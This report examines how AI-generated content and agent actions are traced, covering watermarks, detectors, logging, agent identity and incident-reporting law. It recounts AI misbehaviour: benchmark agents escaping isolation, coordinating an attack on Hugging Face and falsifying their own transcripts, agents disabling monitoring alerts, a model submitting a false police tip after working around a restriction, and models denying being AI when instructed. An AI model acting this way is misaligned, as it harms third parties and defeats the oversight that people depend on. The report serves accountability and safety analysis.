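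Searching a model's stored outputs for text with a similar meaning can work where a watermark fails, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 million stored outputs. The search found 80–97% of paraphrased texts and wrongly matched 1% of human-written ones. That false-match rate is low enough for a match to serve as a lead, but it is more than 200 times the rate in the watermark example. At 1%, a search of ten million human-written posts would produce about 100,000 false matches. A popular service also produces far more than 15 million texts, so searching them would take more computation and coincidental matches would be more likely.

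Of the four methods, only a record can lead directly to a user, if the provider stores the account with the output. It is also the most intrusive method. The first draft of the EU code required logging "where necessary", but the final version made it optional, according to the law firm Freshfields. Providers that log under the code must record only outputs, keep them for a limited time and give users control over what is stored. They also cannot rely on records alone.

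### Detectors that use no mark

If a model adds no mark and its provider keeps no records, investigators have only the content to examine. Detectors such as Pangram look for statistical habits that distinguish AI text from human writing. Anthropic mentions one such habit, the overuse of the word "quietly". Image detectors look for similar traces, such as patterns that image generators leave in fine detail. Since these tools need no key, they can also examine the output of open-weight models. They can sometimes suggest a family of models but rarely identify a specific model with enough confidence for an investigation.

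Early detectors of AI-written text were poor. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023. In the company's tests, it recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, in a set of 100 AI-written and 900 human-written essays, it would have caught 26 of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 81 of the others. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of English essays by non-native speakers taking a language test.

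The best detectors have improved a lot since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports error rates close to zero for Pangram on medium-length and long passages. But a detector is trained on text from the models available at the time, and text from a new model or a good paraphrasing tool may not have the same patterns. The experts who drafted the EU code did not consider such "forensic" detection mature enough to meet the law's requirements, so the code treats it as an optional extra and lets companies restrict the results to verified experts.

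### Open-weight models

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can mark all of the model's output. It loses this control when it publishes the weights. Most text watermarks are part of the software that chooses each token, and users of an open-weight model run that software themselves, so they can switch the watermark off. In the original public code of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could remove the watermark by disabling a single line.

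Developers can try to train a model's weights so that it watermarks its own text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to do this without special software. However, the models lost this ability when someone fine-tuned them on ordinary text. Many users can do such fine-tuning, which can also remove the guardrails of open-weight models.

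EU law partly reflects this limit. According to the European Commission's July guidelines (2026), the marking duty covers AI systems, including free and open-source ones, but not open-source components such as a model on its own. A company that builds an image app on an open-weight model and offers it in the EU has to mark the app's images. A developer that only published the model's weights doesn't have to, although the Commission encourages it to build in a mark that others can use.

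A person who runs an open-weight image model at home can still produce unmarked pictures. Marking therefore works best on people who use popular services and don't try to hide it. This group probably includes most users, but not the forgers investigators most want to find. A forger can also use an open-weight model to paraphrase marked text from a closed one.

### The EU's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers and "deployers", who use an AI system in a professional capacity. Providers have to add detectable, machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers have to tell people about deepfakes and about AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label the text if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A private individual who makes a deepfake for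 personal use doesn't have to label it, but the provider of the image generator still has to mark it.

The duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, including the labelling of deepfakes, began on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union had amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus, which delayed only the marking duty for generative systems already on the market. Their providers had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

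A provider can meet its duty under Article 50 by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, but a company covered by Article 50 that doesn't sign must still comply with it and show that its own method is adequate. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to the rules.

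The code has these main requirements for providers:

- Images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs need two marks, signed metadata and a hidden watermark. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the metadata criteria.
- Plain text longer than 200 tokens, about 150 words, needs only a watermark, because it cannot carry metadata.
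- Detectors have to be free, apart from fees that small providers may charge for very heavy use. If a text watermark is unreliable, the provider may restrict its detector to verified experts such as regulators, the police, journalists and researchers.
- Signatories may not offer or advertise tools for removing marks.
- By 2 February 2027, signatories have to make their detectors work together. They can pass queries to the right detector automatically, add a public signpost that identifies it, run a shared detector or find a comparable solution.

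Using both layers makes sense because they fail in different ways. A screenshot destroys metadata but often leaves the watermark, while metadata can record the tool and time in a form that is hard to forge. The February deadline matters most for tracing, since until then an investigator may have to query each company separately. According to Anthropic's help page, the company limits its text detector to the expert groups in the code and to some companies that need to check their own Claude outputs. This restriction makes it harder for forgers to test their work, but it also prevents members of the public from using the detector to check a suspicious text.

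*Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, points out that a mark satisfies the law only if people who see the content have a way to detect it. Source code, short captions, grammar correction and translation are exempt from the marking duty. Claude's watermark on translations therefore goes further than the law requires, which adds to the risk that readers will misunderstand it. The duty also excludes an agent's web requests and clicks, because the Commission does not count them as synthetic content. Investigators need logs to trace those actions.

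The maximum fine for breaking the rules is the same as for refusing the AI Office access to a model. The AI Office generally enforces the duty when the same company developed both the general-purpose model and the system, or when the system is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. National authorities handle most other cases. For example, the AI Office would handle a complaint about ChatGPT, while a national authority would normally handle one about a small company's writing app that uses an OpenAI model.

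### China, California and India

Three other jurisdictions had marking rules in force by the end of 2026. The rules differ in how much the marks reveal about a picture's origin and in what platforms must do.

| Place | In force since | Plain text covered? | Hidden information | Visible label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Yes | Type of content, provider's name or code, and a content number | Required if the content could mislead the public |
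| India | 20 February 2026 | No | Permanent metadata with a unique identifier, where technically feasible | Required |
| California | 2 August 2026 | No | Provider, system and version, time, and a unique identifier | Provider has to offer the option |

China's labelling measures require providers to add the marks, users to declare AI content when they post it, and platforms to check the metadata. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if it finds a mark, and as suspected if it finds only other signs of AI. A provider may leave out the visible label at a user's request, but must then keep a log, including who received the content, for at least six months. This lets the authorities trace unlabelled content to a user, which the EU's marks do not allow.

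An amendment to India's rules for online platforms covers realistic synthetic audio, video and still pictures. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. The amendment also cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post. Three hours leave little time to examine a picture, so platforms will probably rely on marks and automatic detectors and remove some genuine material by mistake.

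California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool for detecting pictures, video and audio made by their own systems. The legislature delayed the law's original start date of January 2026, and it took effect in the same week as the EU's rules, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. Providers face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, large platforms are due to show users any provenance information they find in a file. Websites that offer models for download will also be forbidden to knowingly provide systems that don't add the required marks. This ban addresses open-weight models more directly than the EU's rules do, but it can't reach copies that people already have or stop people from disabling the marks.

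### What institutes contribute

No national AI safety institute enforces any of these laws. Enforcement falls to the attorney general and local government lawyers in California, the internet regulator and other authorities in China, and mainly the IT ministry in India.

The institutes mainly contribute technical advice. In November 2024 NIST, the parent of the American institute, published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4). It reviews metadata, watermarks and detectors, along with ways to test them, and concludes that no single technique is enough. The EU code's two layers follow the same reasoning.

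The International Network adopted a research agenda on synthetic content at its first meeting in San Francisco the same month. The agenda covers the security and robustness of existing methods, the development of new ones, and ways to prevent models from producing harmful content such as sexual images of children. Governments and private funders promised more than $11 million for research. The Network's three joint tests then dealt with other subjects, and its members have concentrated on cyber-attacks, biology and agents.

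Other parts of government have done most of the public testing of detectors. NIST's information technology laboratory runs a programme called GenAI, in which some teams generate content and others try to tell it from human work. Britain's Home Office has organised tests of deepfake detectors. These exercises show how well detectors do on a shared set of samples, but they don't measure how long a company's watermark withstands a skilled attacker.

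The institutes have relevant experience from testing guardrails. They could give an expert a marked text or picture and measure how much time and money it takes to remove the mark, or to forge one. Such tests are needed because the EU code requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but there are no agreed standard ways to measure these qualities. Until such methods exist, companies may rely on their own documented tests, which regulators can review. A regulator that receives two companies' figures may be unable to compare them, just as governments could not compare developers' safety reports before the institutes existed.

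### The privacy objection

A government could use the marks that help trace forgers to trace its critics too. A watermark could contain an account number, metadata could reveal a photographer's name or location, and a provider's records could show everything a user asked a model to write. Checking a document can also expose its contents, because the person checking it has to send it to the company that runs the detector.

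The usual reply to privacy concerns is that a mark only needs to identify the AI system. Anthropic says its watermark and key contain nothing about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. The EU code discourages private information in the metadata it asks for. It also requires detectors to delete submitted content immediately, and encourages companies to let people submit a fingerprint instead of the whole document. California's law forbids the detectors it covers from revealing personal information they find in a file.

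The reply is convincing for a watermark that is the same for every user, but less so for the unique identifiers in California and India, because a provider that keeps account records may be able to match an identifier to a person. China's six-month log is meant to allow such matching. Users also have to trust the provider, since nobody without the key can check what a hidden signal contains. Independent testers could check this under confidentiality.

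Privacy also limits what the authorities can learn in an emergency. If the false picture of the power station carries a mark without personal information, they can find out which company's system made it, and perhaps when. To identify the user, they have to ask the company for its account records, normally through a legal process, and the company may no longer have them.

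## Tracing an action back to an agent and its operator

A watermark can point investigators to a company, but much of what an agent does leaves no content to mark. It can delete a file, open an account or change one number in a database, and none of these actions produces enough text to hold a watermark. Even if an agent sends a watermarked email, the mark shows only whose model probably wrote it, and that model may be running thousands of agents for different customers at once. Investigators need records of agents' actions to find out which agent sent the email, who was running it and who gave it the task.

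### The records investigators need

Usually no single company has all the records.

| Record | Who usually has it | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account | The website where the action took place | Whose name the agent acted under |
| Credentials, such as a password or access key | The website, and whoever issued them | How the agent got in, and who else could have done so |
| Timestamps | Everyone involved | Which entries in different companies' logs belong to the same event |
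| Host, the computer the agent ran on | The cloud or internet provider | Which customer was using that computer |
| Tool calls, an agent's commands and the results | The company running the agent | What the agent did, and what it had read beforehand |
| System instructions | The company running the agent | Which rules the agent had |
| Model version | The company running the agent, and the model's developer | Which model to test when trying to reproduce the behaviour |
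| Person or company that gave the task | The company running the agent | Who asked for the work, and what they asked for |

In a hypothetical case, a city pays its suppliers through a website. At 3:12 a.m., someone changes a building firm's bank details, and the city's next payment meant for the firm goes to a stranger.

The website's log shows that the change was made from the bookkeeper's account at the firm, and it shows the internet address used. The account name alone would identify only the bookkeeper, who was asleep. The address belongs to a cloud provider, which can look up which customer was using it at 3:12. The time has to be accurate because the provider may reassign the address to another customer soon afterwards.

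That customer is a company that sells bookkeeping agents, and it had 2,000 of them running that night. Its tool-call log shows that one agent, working for the building firm, entered the new bank details. The bookkeeper had given the agent a password and asked it to keep the firm's details up to date. Without this log, the company could say only that one of its agents was probably responsible.

The log also contains a forged email that the agent read at 3:11, which appeared to come from the firm's bank and announced a new account number. If the company had logged the agent's commands but not what it read, investigators could not have distinguished a fraud from a mistake by the model or a theft by the bookkeeper. With the model version and system instructions, the company can rerun the agent on the same email and see how often the forgery deceives it.

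The trail has now led to the bookkeeping company that operates the agent and to its customer. Neither meant to steal anything. A court may still have to decide who bears the loss, and the police have to begin a new search for the forger, starting with the email.

Good records also limit the disruption. Japan AISI warns that operators who cannot tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to. Without its log, the bookkeeping company might have had to stop all 2,000 agents. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to list in advance the access keys and accounts that their software uses.

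### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has logging duties for high-risk systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and certain police work. There are three main duties:

- Article 12: a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and notice substantial changes to it.
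- Article 19: the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- Article 26: the deployer must do the same with the logs it controls.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act. For AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

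The Act details the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, a provider could arguably comply without recording everything in the table above. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category. The invented bookkeeping agent and a general coding agent probably do, which would leave their operators to decide what to log.

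### Giving agents their own identity

The agent and the bookkeeper used the same password, so the city's website could not distinguish between them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes such sharing as common. Many agents also carry a long-lived access key, which works for anyone who has a copy, so it does not prove who used it. Agents on a personal computer often run under the owner's account, so the computer logs their actions as the owner's.

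The alternative is to give each agent its own identifier and limited permission to act for someone:

1. The company running the agent registers it under a unique identifier and records who is responsible for it.
2. The user signs in and approves a particular kind of task.
3. A server issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that names the agent and the user and lists the actions the agent may take.
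4. The website checks the token before each action and logs both names.

In the invented case, the log would have shown at once that an agent had acted for the bookkeeper. If the token had allowed the agent only to read invoices, the website would have rejected the change.

Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a standard that many websites use to give apps limited access to an account, can issue such tokens. An extension requires the agent to prove that it also holds a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. A thief who controls the agent's whole computer may still be able to use both the token and the key.

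In February 2026, the American government's CAISI launched an initiative to support industry-led agent standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The same month, the NCCoE, a cybersecurity centre at NIST, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). Its questions include how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them, how to protect logs from tampering, and how to track the prompts and data that influenced an action. The forged email in the invented case shows why the last question matters.

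The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST plans a project to demonstrate the technology. In November, the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. Schlenoff, a standards specialist, pointed out in a 2026 keynote that there were no consensus standards for agents yet.

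The first stage of NIST's project covers agents inside organisations, where the employer controls both the agents and the systems they use. That is a reasonable place to start, but outside agents from untrusted sources, which Booth and colleagues leave for later, will be the hardest for investigators to trace.

Asking a person to approve each step may not reliably establish responsibility. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. The log would then show that someone approved an action, but not that they understood it.

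### Asking a system whether it is an AI

Someone who receives a suspicious call or message can also ask whether they are talking to AI. UK AISI's *RealityTest*, published in June 2026, measures how often models disclose that they are AI. The institute asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would find out, and collected 3,152 typed and spoken queries in five languages. Only 31% of people asked directly. Others requested a cupcake recipe, or asked whether the caller was married or could join a video call.

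The researchers then put these queries to 17 text models and six speech models in realistic scenarios. When asked directly, text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the query explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, and the choice of model only 10–18%. A test that uses only "Are you an AI?" would therefore be a poor guide to how models answer in real conversations.

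Adding "Never say you are AI" to the system instructions cut the rate at which models disclosed that they were AI to between 3% and 27% across all models tested. This is a serious weakness because a fraudster who runs an agent also writes its instructions. Even without such an instruction, models disclosed less often in scenarios involving scams or fake dating profiles than in customer service. The models tested included GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so newer ones may behave differently.

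*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) treats disclosure as a property of the model's behaviour: the model says it is an AI when asked. This behaviour could carry over to every product built on the model, unlike a label that each website has to add. But a denial is currently almost worthless as evidence, and an honest "yes" does not reveal who runs the agent.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

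In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done.

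Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs. A victim's logs can show what happened to its systems, but rarely which of 700 agents was responsible. These agents also used stolen credentials and worked partly from someone else's cloud environment, so the account names and internet addresses pointed to the wrong people.

The investigators therefore relied mainly on two sets of records from OpenAI. One was a copy of the storage area that the agents used as a message board. Its 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files, came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was a collection of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

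METR could see which agent had started a piece of work and which had acted on it by matching a message to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it. One agent set up the main board. Another, with the same task and a larger budget, took over its research and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work directly or indirectly from this coordinator. Other agents later took charge of the attack itself.

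This makes it harder to say who gave an agent its task. OpenAI instructed the agents to use one specified weakness in a test program, so the attack went well beyond those instructions. Once they reached the board, agents also took assignments from one another. A log of only the person who launched the test would have left out most of the chain of command.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. METR found points where an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, METR hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from the known times around it. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The hidden times came disproportionately from stretches with many clock readings, so errors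 elsewhere are probably larger.

The first set of transcripts also missed most of the activity. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later tried to trace about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and found an author in that set for only 25% of them. It then searched for every benchmark transcript that mentioned the board. Using this larger set, METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact command that had posted them, and six more to a likely author. The 95% Wilson interval for 99 successes in 100 is about 95% to nearly 100%.

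The agents had trouble identifying one another too. On 13 July, one of them admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages under 19 names. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key, but nothing tied the key to a particular agent in OpenAI's records. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

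Several things remain uncertain:

- Missing records: the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board, because some break off early and others lost material when an agent's computer was reset. Agents also exchanged some information elsewhere.
- False records: in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified what the transcript showed about its commands. All the cases found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery might have gone unnoticed.
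- Altered messages: agents had gained administrator rights over the message board's storage by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages significantly but cannot rule it out.
- The sudden stop: many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why.
- The cause: how training produced this behaviour was outside the scope of the investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover such causes and accepts that a full one could take weeks or months.

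The main account of who did what seems solid because it rests on two sets of records that largely agree. The claim that agents rarely tried to hide from humans is weaker, since it depends on AI searches of the agents' reasoning, which would be most likely to miss well-hidden attempts.

### The case against keeping more records

A log that large is hard to use. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing, or about $300 per transcript. The AI analysts produced over a thousand pages, but one overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so the analysts might also have judged those agents too leniently.

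Better-organised logs would solve part of this problem. If every command had an exact timestamp and every message had a reliable agent identifier, METR would not have had to reconstruct them. To prevent forgeries, the company can keep the log on a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

Privacy is a stronger objection. The log used to solve the bookkeeping case also contains the building firm's emails, and an agent that arranges medical appointments would leave a record of its user's illnesses. Detailed logs are also attractive to thieves because, according to NIST, organisations often leave access keys unprotected in them. A company could keep a brief list of actions for a long time and delete the full text sooner. That would protect users, but if the building firm noticed the missing payment after the deletion, nobody could find the forged email in the log.

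Companies also worry about trade secrets. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and removed some details of the model's training and the agents' budgets. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Confidential access allowed a serious investigation, but the public has to trust the investigators' judgement. METR admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, though it stands by its conclusions.

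Logging rules are least effective against people who run an open-weight model on their own computer, because they can switch off the log or delete it. Investigators then have only the records of the website the agent used, the internet provider and perhaps a payment company. A website could refuse sensitive actions, such as changes to bank details, unless an agent presents a valid identity. But an agent with a stolen password can pass for a person, so the website would also have to ask its human users for stronger proof of who they are.

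## What operators must report after an incident, and to whom

Even when logs show which agent did the damage and who ran it, the law does not always require the operator to report the incident. As of December 2026, the duty depends mainly on where the developer does business and how much harm has occurred. California and the EU require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Britain and the US federal government have no general duty to report an AI incident. None of these laws requires reports to go directly to a national AI safety institute.

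### When an event becomes reportable

In 2024 the OECD proposed defining an AI incident as an event in which an AI system causes harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Legislators have set a much higher threshold for reporting.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". The definition, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reprints, covers an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of four results:

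- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters a lot because it covers cases like a triage program that gives a stroke patient low priority, where a doctor who relies on it may start treatment too late. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warned that it would be hard to apply the threshold for a serious incident uniformly. For example, two national authorities could easily disagree about whether a three-day network failure is "irreversible".

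California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
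- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

New York's RAISE Act has the same list. Only the deception case can cover a warning sign, because the others all require harm.

The reporting deadlines also run from different events. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York's governor had proposed California's terms, but legislators negotiated a shorter deadline and an earlier start, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In the EU, a provider must report a serious incident as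 soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system was involved, and the final deadline runs from the day it learns of the incident.

All of these deadlines depend on when the company learns what happened, so a developer that barely monitors its agents could discover an incident months late and still report on time.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
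| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Set by national law |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Serious incident or serious cybersecurity breach involving a model with systemic risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Authorities must protect trade secrets | None under the Code; 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act |
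| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
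| Britain | No general duty for AI | None | The developer's choice | By agreement | None |
| US federal government | No general duty for AI | None | The developer's choice | By agreement | None |

A "widespread infringement" is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Article 73's reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems. Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for those systems, the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

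Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission (2025) left this duty out of its draft guidance on Article 73. The voluntary Code of Practice sets a deadline in days, and asks for an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the end of the incident. Developers that haven't signed the Code must still report, but they have no fixed deadline.

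Two days is very little time to investigate a complicated failure, so the European Commission's *Article 73*, as amended up to July 2026, allows an incomplete first report. The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. If a deployer such as a hospital gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains.

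The American penalties are small. Every frontier developer has to report, but both states fine only those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. New York also requires a report to its new office even if the developer has already warned the police, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein.

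### One incident under every rule

Suppose an IT company uses an agent built on an American developer's frontier model. On day 0, the agent wipes settings across a European hospital's network while looking for a fault. The hospital tells the developer the same day. On day 2, a patient dies because doctors cannot open the patient's records, and the developer learns of this at once. The developer has signed the EU Code and is large enough for the penalties in both state laws to apply.

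| Rule | Does it apply? | Last day to report | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law | Probably, to the hospital | Day 1 for a first warning | National cybersecurity authority |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Day 2 if the disruption is irreversible; day 12 for the death | AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not | Would be the same as under the Code | National market surveillance authority |
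| SB 53 | Yes, if the developer lost control of the model | Day 17; day 3 if other patients are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; on day 3, a suitable authority |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, if the developer lost control of the model | Day 5; day 3 if other patients are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; on day 3, a suitable authority |
| Britain and US federal government | No | None | None |

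Article 73 probably doesn't apply to a general IT agent, which is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems in sectors that NIS2 covers, the Commission's draft guidance would leave most incidents to the sector's own rules. Providers of these systems would use Article 73 only to report violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

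The Code's two-day limit applies only to "irreversible" disruption. If technicians restored the network from backups on day 1, the developer could reasonably argue that the limit never applied. The AI Office might then receive no report until day 12.

California's 24-hour rule has a worse gap because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. While the network is down but nobody has been hurt, the event probably doesn't qualify, so the rule wouldn't require a warning on day 0, when one might have saved the patient. SB 53 also doesn't define "loss of control". If a criminal had told the agent to attack the hospital, the developer could argue that the model had done what its user wanted, and that a single death was not reportable.

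No national institute has a right to receive incident reports. In California, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, so CAISI, the American testing centre, might receive one. California's law doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office has wider discretion, since the text published by the New York State Senate lets it share reports with "other governmental entities". Britain's institute would probably have to learn of an incident from the developer or another government.

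The hospital could also file its own report in California. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center has a confidential portal that is open to both developers and the public, but the state is only required to review developers' reports.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. US government agencies ran some of the sites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

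The best-known case dates from 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Claude filled out a form there, saying it might have information about a killing. In a separate incident, a model that should have stopped before submitting forms submitted them to a government website, which Anthropic did not name.

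Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the false tip. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably took up little of the detectives' time. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and pointed out that their cases involve grieving families, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic considered the incidents' overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

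None of the rules in the table would clearly have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the model did not deceive its developer. California would probably not have required a report even for a tip that falsely accused a neighbour of murder, though such a tip could have seriously harmed the neighbour.

A stricter deadline would not have solved the problem either. New York's 72-hour period would have started only when Anthropic learned enough to suspect an incident, and part of the delay came before the company noticed the tip. To shorten that part, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the incident, because the police might never have connected a spam message to an AI company's test.

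### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

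The legal grounds named at the top of the complaint are unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53's reporting duty. A breach of SB 53 could still in principle support an unfair competition claim, because the unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The attack caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The only remaining ground for reporting is deception, but METR's investigators concluded that the agents rarely tried to hide from humans. The EU Code seems closer to covering the attack because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the agents ran on experimental models, and it is unclear how far the duties for models on the EU market apply to these.

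A second episode fits the deception case better. According to the lawsuit, as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this deceptively and in a way that raised catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot check whether OpenAI did so, because such reports are confidential.

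*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators over 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have had no duty to publish most of the others, so part of the state's case is that the company misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

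OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since July. These are fair points about its conduct after the attack, but they don't answer the charge that it wasn't watching its agents closely enough beforehand.

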